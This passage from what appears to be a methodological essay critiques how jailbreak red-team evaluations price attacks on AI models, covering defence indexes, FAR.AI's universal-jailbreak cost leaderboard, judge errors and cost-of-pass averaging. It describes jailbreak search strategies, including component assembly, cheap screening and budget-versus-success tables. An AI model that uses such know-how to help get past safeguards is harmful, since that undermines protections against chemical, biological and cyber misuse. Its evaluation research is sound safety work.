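| Runs all three | 3.43 | 101 | 29 |

The defence is equally strong in both rows, but the index drops from 50 to 29. *TRACE* presents the index as a way to normalise out each attack's units of effort. Division removes the units, but the stopping rule still affects the result. The indexes for X-Teaming and Crescendo are therefore not directly comparable with the other five, and are probably too low relative to them.

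The evaluator could easily fix this by counting every successful conversation, which gives three conversations for 3p successes, or 1/p conversations per success. Alternatively, the evaluator could keep the full records but leave out the cost of any conversation after the first success.

In both attacks, each conversation still ends when it succeeds, so some negative covariance remains.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) shows how counting the full step budget for every attack can hide differences in effort. Its adjusted ASR reduces the score for each success by 0.2 times the square of the fraction of the step budget used. In the paper's experiments, the PAIR attack ran all 20 iterations. Its ASRs on three models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its adjusted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each adjusted score is exactly 80% of the original, so every success received the maximum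 deduction. The adjusted score therefore adds no information about how quickly PAIR succeeded.

Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR lost more than GCG, another attack, because its iterations cost more. The full deduction is enough to explain the difference. GCG also ran its entire budget of 250 iterations, but Menon and Cheng counted only the cost of the steps up to its best candidate.

### Two jailbreaks in 120

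ICON's index of 121.9 depends on two jailbreaks. With only one, the index would have been about 245, and with none it would have been infinite. The researchers trained TRACE in two stages, and after the first stage ICON succeeded three times, for an index of 82.9. The second stage prevented one more jailbreak, which raised the index by 47%. If both stages had the same true ASR and the jailbreak counts were independent, the counts would still differ by at least one about 80% of the time.

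The exact 95% interval for an ASR of 2 in 120 runs from 0.20% to 5.9%. Average effort stays close to six attempts throughout that range, so the index changes almost in inverse proportion to the ASR:

121.9 × 1.67 / 5.9 ≈ 35 and 121.9 × 1.67 / 0.20 ≈ 1,000

Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals unnecessarily wide and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that also works with few observations. Here it gives an index between 35 and about 440. But they tested the methods on success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so very few of their simulations had a rate near 1%. At a true ASR of 0.4%, below the Wilson interval's lower limit, two or more jailbreaks would still occur in about 8% of evaluations, so the exact interval is safer for an attack that almost always fails.

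The judge's errors add to the uncertainty. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured ASR is the judge's true positive rate times the true ASR, plus its false positive rate times one minus the true ASR. In the ICON test, the attack made more than 700 attempts on the defended model. If the judge wrongly counted one in 355 failed attempts as a success, it would report two jailbreaks on average even if the defence had never failed.

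The lower limit of 35 is still a strong result, since five of the six rival defences had an index of 2.0 or less against ICON. The sixth, NBF, scored 31.3 with nine jailbreaks.

### The standard error of a ratio of two ratios

Both costs in the index depend on a random number of successes, so the index's uncertainty is easiest to calculate on the log scale. *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives the approximate variance of a log ratio as the delta-method variance of the ratio divided by the ratio squared. Applying this formula first to each cost and then to the ratio of the two costs gives the standard error of the index.

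Let s_D be the relative standard error of the cost with the defence and s_B that of the cost without it. If the evaluator measured them on separate sets of requests, the log-scale standard error is

√(s_D² + s_B²)

*Epidemiology of Rounding Error* uses this form for two independent risk ratios. If both costs come from the same requests, it becomes

√(s_D² + s_B² − 2 r s_D s_B)

where r is the correlation between the two estimated costs. The 95% interval then follows in the same way as for a single cost per success.

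An evaluator with the full records can calculate the log-scale standard error of the index directly. For each request on the defended model, the evaluator divides the cost by the average cost and subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) divided by the ASR. The evaluator then does the same for the undefended model and subtracts the second result from the first. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of requests. It includes the covariance from early stopping and the correlation from using the same requests on both models.

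Bowyer and colleagues recommend this kind of pairing because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and a positive correlation reduces the standard error. Pairing would not help much with ICON. The relative standard error is about 0.71 with the defence and roughly 0.1 without it, so the combined error is about 0.71 if the two costs are uncorrelated and 0.61 if they are perfectly correlated. At 0.71, the interval is about 30 to 490. Its upper limit is well below the exact method's 1,000 because the log-scale approximation is poor with two successes.

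Comparing two defences is simpler, because their indexes for a given attack share the same undefended cost. *The Epidemiologic Comparison of Two Correlated Relative Risks* (Efird, Dupuis and colleagues, 2025) analyses a clinical trial with the same structure, in which two drugs share a control group. The covariance between the two risk ratios equals the control group's contribution to each variance, so subtracting it twice from the sum of the variances removes that contribution. Likewise, dividing one defence's index by another's cancels the undefended cost and any error in it.

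Efird and colleagues also suggest that the covariance becomes unimportant in large samples, but it shrinks at the same rate as the variances. In their example, leaving out the covariance makes the standard error 11% too large with 60 patients per group, and would do the same with 6,000 patients per group and the same proportions.

The table compares defences by dividing the first one's index by the second's. The intervals treat the jailbreak counts as independent because pairing them would require the results for each request.

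| Attack | Defences compared | Jailbreaks | Ratio of indexes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | TRACE, second stage and first stage | 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 to 8.8 |
| ICON | TRACE and NBF | 2 and 9 | 3.9 | 0.8 to 18 |
| ActorAttack | TRACE and STAIR | 5 and 12 | 2.5 | 0.9 to 7.0 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | TRACE and STAIR | 26 and 51 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 4.0 |

*TRACE* reports that the defence more than doubles STAIR's index on both ActorAttack and Chain-of-Attacks. The two estimates are nearly identical, but only the interval for Chain-of-Attacks excludes 1. These intervals also use the approximation for rare successes, which is less accurate for Chain-of-Attacks. Even if all of that attack's successes had come in the first iteration, making the covariance as negative as possible, the interval would be 1.5 to 4.3, which still excludes 1.

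### Whether the number of requests matters

The number of requests cancels out of the formula for cost per jailbreak, as *TRACE* points out, but it still affects the bias and the uncertainty.

Suppose ICON's true ASR against the defence is 1 in 60. Among evaluations with at least one jailbreak, the average reported cost would be about 56% too low with 30 requests, 15% too high with 120 and 1% too high with 6,000.

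The number of requests also determines how strongly a result supports one ASR over another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. For example, if 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 0.1% against 0.05% is 0.77, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

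The same calculation can compare an ASR of 1 in 60 with one of 1 in 120, which would roughly double ICON's index. Two jailbreaks in 120 requests favour the higher ASR by a factor of only

2² × (0.9833 / 0.9917)^118 ≈ 1.5

Twenty jailbreaks in 1,200 requests would favour it by a factor of about 50, although the ASR and the reported cost per jailbreak would be practically the same. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take about 100 jailbreaks, which at this ASR means 6,000 requests and almost 36,000 attempts.

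## FAR.AI's leaderboard: pricing attacks that never succeeded

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, tested the safeguards of four leading AI models and published the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for each. It found none for two of them, so their cost per success had a zero in the denominator. Timm and colleagues instead report a lower bound of $14,200 for those two models.

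The researchers randomly assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks from a stock of known components and tried them all on every model. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak is universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%). To save money, the researchers first tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these were tried on the full 72.

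| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 | Cost per universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

The counts include every jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. No candidate was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology, so FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is wrong to describe the $58 as enough for an attack that works on Grok in every domain.

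FAR.AI intended to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but as of late November 2026 its *News* page listed no later edition. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. It measures their safeguards by the chance that a single attempt breaks them, not by cost.

### Whether the ranking survives

The two finite costs are ratios of means, in which one attempt is a candidate's whole passage through the three stages. Multiplying each cost by its count gives total spending of about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. With the totals fixed, the exact Poisson intervals for the counts give these 95% intervals for the long-run cost:

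| Model | Interval for the expected count | Interval for the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 48.4 to 80.6 | $45 to $75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 to 28.5 | $176 to $469 |

The intervals are far apart, so the ranking holds. A universal jailbreak costs 4.8 times as much on Gemini as on Grok, with a log-scale interval of 2.8 to 8.1. Better safeguards explain only part of that difference. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks, but each candidate also cost about $5.00 to test on Gemini and $3.65 on Grok. If Google cut its prices, jailbreaks would become cheaper to find even if the safeguards stayed the same.

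Cost and success are positively correlated here because promising candidates go on to the longer and more expensive stages, so treating the total cost as fixed makes the intervals slightly too wide. But many candidates share components and may succeed or fail together, which would make the intervals too narrow if the result is meant to apply to attackers with a different stock of components. This clustering would have to multiply the variance about ninefold before the interval for the cost ratio reached 1.

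### The modelled cost of finding one jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also calculate a more elaborate cost, because a real attacker may need only one jailbreak. Stopping at the first success does not by itself change the average cost, as Wald's identity shows. Their model gives different figures because it adds a strict reliability test and a discount for similar jailbreaks.

The modelled attacker takes the candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. The attacker drops any candidate with fewer than four successes, tests the others on 103 requests in total, and stops at the first one that succeeds on at least 75%. The expected cost is

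price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

where an attempt is now a single candidate tried on a single request.

The price per attempt is an average based on the tokens used and the developer's prices. The average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s, where s is the average chance of passing the 8-request screen. The total of 103 attempts for a candidate that passes comes from a standard sample-size calculation for telling an 85% success rate from a 75% one.

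The model weights each candidate by its chance of passing both tests, then divides the number of candidates by the sum of the weights to get the number of candidates per success. The chance of passing the longer test rises steeply around the 75% bar, partly because the model marks down borderline candidates. That chance is about 1% for a candidate with an observed success rate of 70%, 37% at 75%, and 97% at 80%.

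The redundancy factor depends on how many components the successful candidates share. For k equally good jailbreaks, where each pair has the same overlap ρ, it simplifies to

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

This factor has the same form as the correction for several attempts on one harmful request. For ten jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have nothing in common, 2.8 if their overlap is 0.2, and 10 if their components are identical.

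The table gives the modelled costs with and without the 8-request screen. An attacker who skips the screen makes all 103 attempts with every candidate.

| Domain | Grok, screened | Grok, unscreened | Gemini, screened | Gemini, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
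| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Screening cuts the cost of the search by a factor of 5 to 11. The maximum reduction is a factor of about 13, which would require every candidate to fail after 8 attempts instead of using 103.

Grok is cheaper to jailbreak than Gemini in all four domains with finite costs, but the ranking of the domains depends on the measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average of $24 for cyber attacks on Grok and presents cyber as Grok's weakest domain. In the model, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four domains with finite costs, at $206. Near-duplicates among the cyber jailbreaks could explain part of the reversal.

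The redundancy factor is hard to justify as part of the expected cost. Timm and colleagues argue that one slightly larger needle in a haystack is harder to find than hundreds of scattered ones, but their attacker draws candidates at random, so only the number of working candidates matters. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, the attacker finds the first after 91 draws on average, whether the ten are identical or have nothing in common. If they are identical, however, the model's expected cost is that of 1,000 draws. Similarity does matter to a developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix, but it doesn't change the expected cost of finding the first.

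The dollar amounts also depend on how much proof the attacker wants. To distinguish smaller differences in success rate, the longer test would need up to 441 attempts instead of 103, and the modelled cost would rise roughly in proportion. Raising the threshold for universality to 85% reduces the longer test to 60 attempts and so lowers the modelled cost, even though a more reliable jailbreak should not be cheaper to find. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the cost model is better for comparing safeguards than for pricing an attack.

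### No success in 1,000 candidates

When no attack succeeds, the sum of the weights is close to zero and the modelled cost grows without limit, so the researchers replace the sum with a value from the rule of three, a standard bound for events that have not yet been observed.

Suppose n independent attempts all fail. If each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

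(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. If p were larger than 3/n, the probability of n failures in a row would be below 5%. If an attempt costs μ on average, the long-run cost per success, μ/p, is therefore at least μn/3. Since μn is the total spent, an evaluator who spends a given amount without a success can be 95% confident that the long-run cost per success is at least a third of that amount.

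For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,000 candidates failed, which implies that the share of universal jailbreaks is below 0.3% and that a random search would need at least 334 candidates per success on average. Because the components allow more than 100 million combinations, there could still be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The researchers also tried 500 candidates that an experienced tester had assembled by hand. Of these, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but again none were for the other two models. An evaluator cannot add the 500 to the 1,000, because they are not random draws from the same pool. The 500 alone show that fewer than about 0.6% of candidates assembled this way would be universal for either of those two models.

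### Where the $14,200 comes from

At 103 attempts each, 334 candidates take about 34,400 attempts, so a cost of $14,200 implies a price of about 41 cents per attempt. By the one-third rule, $14,200 is the bound from a test that made 103 attempts with each of 1,000 candidates and cost about $42,500.

That calculation applies to an attacker who skips the screen, but the report gives the same bound for one who uses it. When nearly all candidates fail the screen, the attacker makes only about 8 attempts with each candidate, so at 41 cents an attempt the bound would be roughly $1,100.

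The bound is also the same for Grok in biology, although attempts on Grok were much cheaper. The 1,000 candidates accounted for at least 40,000 attempts on Grok, which cost about $3,650 in total, or at most 9 cents each. At that price, the bound would be no more than about $3,100 without screening.

FAR.AI's headline that the cost of a jailbreak varies "over a hundredfold" compares $58 with $14,200, but these amounts were calculated in different ways. The $58 comes from a search that dropped most candidates early, while the $14,200 appears to include the full 103 attempts for each candidate. The $14,200 bound is 15 to 20 times Grok's cost without such screening, and 2 to 7 times Gemini's.

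The counts support a firmer comparison. A random search needs about 16 candidates per universal jailbreak on Grok, 56 on Gemini, and at least 334 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two therefore require at least about 21 times as many candidates as Grok and six times as many as Gemini, before any difference in price per attempt. The true gap could be a hundredfold or much more, but 1,000 candidates are too few to show it.

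### What an attacker could do with less than $14,200

Timm and colleagues write with 95% confidence that, if these models have a universal jailbreak at all, anyone searching for it "will have to spend at least $14.2k". The bound does not support this claim, even if $14,200 is the right amount, because it applies to the expected cost. A single attacker can spend much less, as with Irregular's challenges.

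If the true share of universal jailbreaks equals the bound, the expected cost is $14,200. An attacker who spends a fraction x of that amount then succeeds with probability about 1 − e^(−x).

| Budget | Chance of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| $730 | 5% |
| $1,420 | 10% |
| $7,100 | 39% |
| $14,200 | 63% |
| $42,500 | 95% |

If 100 attackers each had $7,100, about 39 would succeed. The chance of success is lower if the true share of universal jailbreaks is below the bound. At a share of 0.1%, for example, an attacker with $7,100 has a 15% chance. An accurate claim would be that, with 95% confidence, attackers using this method would have to spend at least $14,200 on average.

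"Using this method" is an important condition. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they cost more to run, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In separate tests, automated adaptive attacks drew 702 confirmed harmful answers from Claude Fable 5, while most fixed attacks almost always failed. An attacker with a single question may need only one such answer, even though these answers are not universal jailbreaks.

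### When the judge is wrong

All these costs depend on which responses an automated judge counts as successes. FAR.AI's judge combines three scores from a small language model and accepts a response only if all three are high enough. The researchers compared its decisions with human labels for 600 responses. The judge wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

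By the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, a true success rate of p would on average appear as

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p)

A true rate of 1% would appear as 3.0%, which makes a successful attack seem to cost a third of what it does. A model that never complied would still appear to comply once in every 43 attempts. At a true rate of about 9%, the two kinds of error cancel. Above that, successful attacks look too expensive. A true rate of 50%, for example, would appear as 39%.

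An evaluator can reverse the formula by subtracting the false-positive rate, 0.023, from the measured rate and dividing by 0.741. But the false-positive rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 4.4%. If the measured rate is 3.0%, the corrected rate could be as high as 2.6%, or 39 attempts per success. It could also be zero, in which case the cost per success is not finite. Gray Swan reports a 1.4% chance of a break for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse. With FAR.AI's false-positive rate, the measured rate would be higher than 1.4% even for a model with perfect safeguards.

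The way FAR.AI chose the 600 responses also affects these rates. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers took roughly equal numbers that the judge had accepted and rejected. If the judge normally rejects most responses, this sample contains too few rejections, so the false-negative rate is too low and the false-positive rate too high. Of the 206 rejected responses in the sample, 58 were real jailbreaks, or 28%. Of the 194 accepted ones, 188 were real. If the judge accepted 10% of all responses and those shares held, the true success rate would be

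0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.28 ≈ 35%

Attacks on such a model would cost less than a third of what they appeared to cost.

The researchers drew 200 responses at random from two more robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None was a real jailbreak, but the judge wrongly accepted two, a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a true success rate of 1% would appear as about 1.8% instead of 3.0%. Judge errors therefore tend to make robust models look weaker and weak models look stronger.

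The published error rates may be somewhat too low for another reason. After the first comparison, the researchers relabelled the 84 responses where the judge and the human disagreed, without seeing either verdict. This changed 18 of the human labels to match the judge. They did not recheck the responses where the two had agreed, so the review could only lower the measured error rates.

### Judge errors and the 75% bar

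False positives have almost no effect on the number of universal jailbreaks. With a 2.3% error rate on each response, a useless candidate would have about a 1 in 55,000 chance of reaching four successes out of eight. This assumes that errors are independent. The chance could be higher for an attack whose output repeatedly confused the judge.

False negatives matter much more, because the judge misses some successful attacks, so a jailbreak has to succeed nearly every time to score 75%. The table lists the true success rate that would appear as 75% in each domain, given the judge's error rates there.

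| Domain | Successes that the judge missed | True rate that appears as 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 97% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | over 100% |
| Biological | 33.3% | over 100% |

In biology, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average and have only about an 8% chance of counting as universal. The lack of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini in biology is therefore weak evidence of good safeguards. The judge also missed the fewest successes in cyber, which may partly explain why cyber had the lowest simple average cost on Grok.

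However, the miss rate cannot be the same for every jailbreak, because the researchers did find universal jailbreaks for explosives on both models, and ten in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The best jailbreaks may produce fuller answers that the judge is less likely to miss. Timm and colleagues say they may have undercounted the jailbreaks, in which case $58 and $278 are too high.

### Successes that do not repeat

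Even when the judge is right, an attack that works once may fail the next time, because the model's output varies. In 2026 tests covering several attacks, models and judges, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak prompt had to succeed more than once. One prompt, from a method with a published ASR of 80%, worked in only five of ten repeated attempts. A fall in ASR from 80% to 50% raises the cost per success by 60%.

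The effect can be larger when evaluators try many candidates and keep the ones that work, since some succeed by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts once each, at $1 per attempt. Ten of them work 90% of the time and the other 990 work 2% of the time. The evaluator should expect about 29 successes, at $35 each. If the evaluator then retries those 29 prompts, about 8.5 should succeed again on average. Counting the cost of both rounds, each repeated success costs about $121.

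FAR.AI's definition of universal protects well against this problem, because a prompt that works 2% of the time has no realistic chance of succeeding on 54 of 72 requests. Luck still matters for jailbreaks near that 75% threshold. If the 72 requests are a sample of those an attacker might make, a jailbreak with a measured success rate of 70% over all such requests has about a 21% chance of passing the final stage, and one with a rate of 80% has about an 11% chance of failing it. Testing the 63 jailbreaks for Grok and the 18 for Gemini on new requests would show how many stay above 75%.

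## Cost-of-pass: averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty

An evaluator who tests many tasks can pool them into one ratio of means, or calculate the cost per success for each task and average those costs, which gives a mean of ratios. Most of the published figures discussed so far are ratios of means, but *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed a mean of ratios.

For a single problem, cost-of-pass is the long-run cost per success, based on the same retry argument as Irregular's measure. It is infinite if the model can never solve the problem. For a set of models, Erol and colleagues take the cost of the cheapest option for each problem and average these costs over all problems with equal weight. They call the result the frontier cost-of-pass.

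The cost-of-pass paper applies the measure to arithmetic, mathematics, science and social-bias questions rather than attacks, but the definition works for any task that either succeeds or fails. The ten models tested came out between May 2024 and January 2025, so the dollar results are mainly of historical interest.

### Two tasks

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. Each attempt costs $1 and succeeds with probability 0.5 on the easy task and 0.01 on the hard one. The long-run cost per success is $2 on the easy task and $100 on the hard one, so the mean of ratios is $51. If the evaluator instead makes one attempt on each task and pools the results, the long-run figure is

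$2 / (0.5 + 0.01) ≈ $3.92

The $3.92 is also an average of $2 and $100, but with unequal weights. The easy task accounts for 0.5 of the 0.51 expected successes, so its $2 gets 98% of the weight. The hard task accounts for half the money spent but gets only 2% of the weight. Pooling weights each task by its successes, while the mean of ratios weights all tasks equally.

The weights change if the evaluator makes several attempts and stops at the first success on each task. With a cap of ten attempts, the easy task almost always succeeds and uses about two attempts. The hard task succeeds 9.6% of the time and uses 9.56 attempts on average. The pooled cost is now

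(2.00 + 9.56) / (0.999 + 0.096) ≈ $10.56

| Attempt cap | Chance of success, easy task | Chance of success, hard task | Pooled cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | $3.92 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3% | $5.22 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | $10.56 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | $40.02 |
| None | 100% | 100% | $51.00 |

With early stopping, the cap made no difference when all requests were equally hard. Here it changes the pooled cost by a factor of 13, although each task's own cost per success stays the same. A higher cap lets the hard task succeed more often, which gives its $100 cost per success more weight. Without a cap, both tasks always succeed, so their weights are equal and the pooled cost equals the mean of ratios. If the evaluator makes ten attempts on each task regardless of the results and counts every success, the pooled cost stays at $3.92.

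*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns of a related mistake with success rates. The formula for the chance of at least one success in several attempts works for a single request, but not for the average success probability of several requests. In the two-task example, the average is 0.255, so the formula would give a 95% success rate after ten attempts, while the actual rate is 55%.

### Which attacker pays which price

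The right figure depends on what the attacker is free to choose.

| Attacker | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wants any success, and picks a task at random for each attempt | $3.92 per success |
| Has many such targets, half of them easy, and abandons each after ten failures | $10.56 per success |
| Must complete both tasks | $102, or $51 per task |
| Has one fixed target | $2 or $100 |

An attacker who can recognise the easy task pays only $2. Otherwise, the attacker should give up quickly, because each failure makes it more likely that the target is hard. With a large supply of targets, raising the limit from one attempt per target to ten almost triples the cost per success.

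The $51 is the average cost for an attacker who is given one of the two tasks at random and has to finish it, but it is not the average cost of either task. A company that wants to know the cost of attacking its own system needs the figure for that system, because an average over other targets can be far too high or too low.

### How unequal real tasks are

Harmful requests differ enough in difficulty for this to matter in practice. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, using several attacks on two models. For each of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, they fitted the requests' success probabilities with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have a success probability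 close to zero.

The table gives the pooled cost under different caps, calculated from their fitted distributions, for two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini scored by the same judge. The calculation assumes early stopping and counts cost in attempts.

| Attempt cap | ADV-LLM, attempts per success | Text Augmentation, attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 100 | 66 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 387 | 169 |

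The cap changes the cost of ADV-LLM by a factor of about 100 and also changes which attack is cheaper. ADV-LLM succeeds more often on the first attempt, but more of its requests almost never succeed, and those requests use most of the attempts when the cap is high. Feng and colleagues observed the same reversal in the attack success rate, where Text Augmentation was ahead by the 15th attempt.

The mean of ratios does not depend on the cap, but it is infinite for the ten of the 12 combinations where α was below 1. The expectation of 1/p under a Beta distribution is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, even though every request in the model has some chance of success. In a real set of 159 requests the average would be finite, but the few hardest requests would dominate it, and it would tend to rise as the evaluator added more. The Beta distribution is only an approximation. Nine of the 12 combinations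 passed a test of fit, one was marginal and two failed.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a result that helps identify the problem without assuming a Beta distribution. On any single task, the chance that k attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over many tasks, it often shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. Under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of success probabilities p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. The expectation of 1/p then involves the integral of p^(b − 2), which is finite near zero only if b is greater than 1. So if ten times as many attempts leave more than a tenth of the unbroken requests still unbroken, an evaluator has reason to suspect that the mean of ratios has no stable value. In their data, Llama 3 8B did not show this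 slow decline, because every request succeeded within the budget.

Ordinary agent tasks vary just as much in difficulty. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. It succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks, compared with the roughly 0.03% expected if its success probability had been 66.5% on every task.

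A time limit can have a similar effect to an attempt cap. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, the first hour accounted for 18% of total spending and 58% of the solved tasks, while the third hour accounted for 51% of spending and 21% of the solved tasks. Stopping the runs after one hour would have reduced the pooled cost per solved task by 69%. Unequal difficulty is only part of the reason, since each step also becomes more expensive as a run gets longer.

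### One unsolved task

If a model never succeeds on one task, the estimated cost for that task is infinite, and so is the mean of ratios. This can happen to a capable model. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. Pooled over all tasks, that is about 1.9 attempts per success. But it failed all 20 attempts on about 54 of the 507 tasks, so its mean of ratios would be infinite.

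Pooling avoids this problem but can hide the failures. *Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) adopts the name cost-of-pass but calculates it as average cost divided by overall accuracy. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved none of the hardest questions, so its cost-of-pass at that level is infinite. For the whole benchmark, it is only $0.13. That figure includes the money spent on the hardest questions, but it is not the cost of solving one of them. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as the "cost-of-pass" for the same model and benchmark.

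Erol and colleagues keep their average finite by including a human expert among the options for each problem. If no model solves a problem, or if the cheapest model costs more than the expert, they use the expert's price. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they estimate that price at $58, from a rate of $100 an hour and about 35 minutes per question.

The expert's price then determines almost the entire result. Llama-3.1-8B had a frontier cost-of-pass of $18.58 on 128 of these questions. An attempt cost about $0.0002, so even a question that it answered correctly only once in eight attempts added almost nothing to the average. The $18.58 is 41/128 of the expert's $58, which corresponds to 41 questions that the model never answered correctly. Llama-3.3-70B also had a frontier cost-of-pass of $18.58, although it was correct on 46.5% of attempts and Llama-3.1-8B on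 only 17.9%. A question answered correctly once in eight attempts adds barely more to the average than one answered correctly all eight times.

Using the expert's price also assumes that the expert almost always succeeds, which Erol and colleagues acknowledge may be false for very hard problems. If experts answered 80% of the questions correctly, a correct answer would cost $72.50, and the figure for Llama-3.1-8B would rise to about $23. The $58 is also a rough estimate, because it combines an expert's hourly rate with the time that skilled non-experts took.

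Using a different labour market can reverse the ranking of two models. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, with an American expert paid $20 per problem, the frontier cost was $2.85 for OpenAI's o1 and $3.41 for DeepSeek-R1. With an Indian expert paid $4.55, it was $1.29 for o1 and $0.84 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was cheaper to run, but the expert had to solve more of the problems, so its frontier cost fell more when the wage was lower. An evaluator of attacks could use a professional hacker's fee in the same way, but a hacker may also fail, and the result would depend just as heavily on the fee.

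The retry argument also holds only if someone can recognise a success. Erol and colleagues show that a model guessing at random on the multiple-choice science questions has a cost-of-pass of about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real model, because guesses cost almost nothing and a fair share of them are right. But the guesser is useless to anyone who does not already know the answers. An attacker can often see whether a break-in worked, but may not be able to tell whether a jailbroken model's technical answer is correct.

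### Few attempts per task

Erol and colleagues made eight attempts per problem with each model. Over 128 problems, that gives 1,024 attempts, which is enough to estimate a model's overall accuracy. But the mean of ratios needs a separate estimate for every problem, and each of these uses only eight attempts.

In the two-task example, eight attempts on the easy task give an average estimate of $2.36, given at least one success, which is 18% too high. On the hard task, the average estimate is $7.86, which is 92% too low, because an estimate from eight attempts cannot exceed $8. Adding more tasks of the same kinds would make the average more precise, but it would still converge to the wrong value. By contrast, the bias of a pooled ratio shrinks as the total number of successes grows, even if each task has only a few attempts.

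If the evaluator records an expert's price instead of infinity when every attempt fails, the error on hard problems changes direction. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B has a 5% chance of answering a science question correctly. Its true cost-of-pass is less than half a cent. But in 66% of evaluations, all eight attempts fail and the evaluator records the expert's price of $58, so the average estimate is about $38.

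The percentile bootstrap intervals that Erol and colleagues calculated show this bias. For all ten models on the science questions, the original estimate falls below the entire interval. Llama-3.1-8B's estimate is $18.58, and its interval runs from $23.11 to $28.09. Resampling can't give a correct answer to a question that has none, but a question with one correct answer in eight has a 34% chance of losing it, which raises its price from a fraction of a cent to $58.

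Resampling therefore raises the estimate, for the same reason that the original estimate was probably already too high. Correcting the bias would mean lowering the $18.58, but Erol and colleagues repeat their comparison with the midpoints of the intervals, which raises the estimates. They conclude that the main findings hold. The ranking of the models is mostly the same, but the dollar amounts are less reliable than the narrow intervals make them look.

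### Picking the cheapest model

Taking the lowest estimate for each problem favours estimates that are low by chance, just as choosing the cheapest token limit does. Suppose ten equally good models each make eight $1 attempts on a problem, and every attempt has a 0.3 chance of success. The true cost per success is $3.33. A single model's estimate averages $4.04, given at least one success, but the lowest of the ten estimates averages $1.87. With twenty such models, the lowest averages $1.67.

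The frontier cost-of-pass can't rise when a new model joins the set, so it would appear to improve even if every new model were exactly as good as the old ones. As with token limits, an evaluator can avoid this by measuring the chosen model's cost on fresh attempts.

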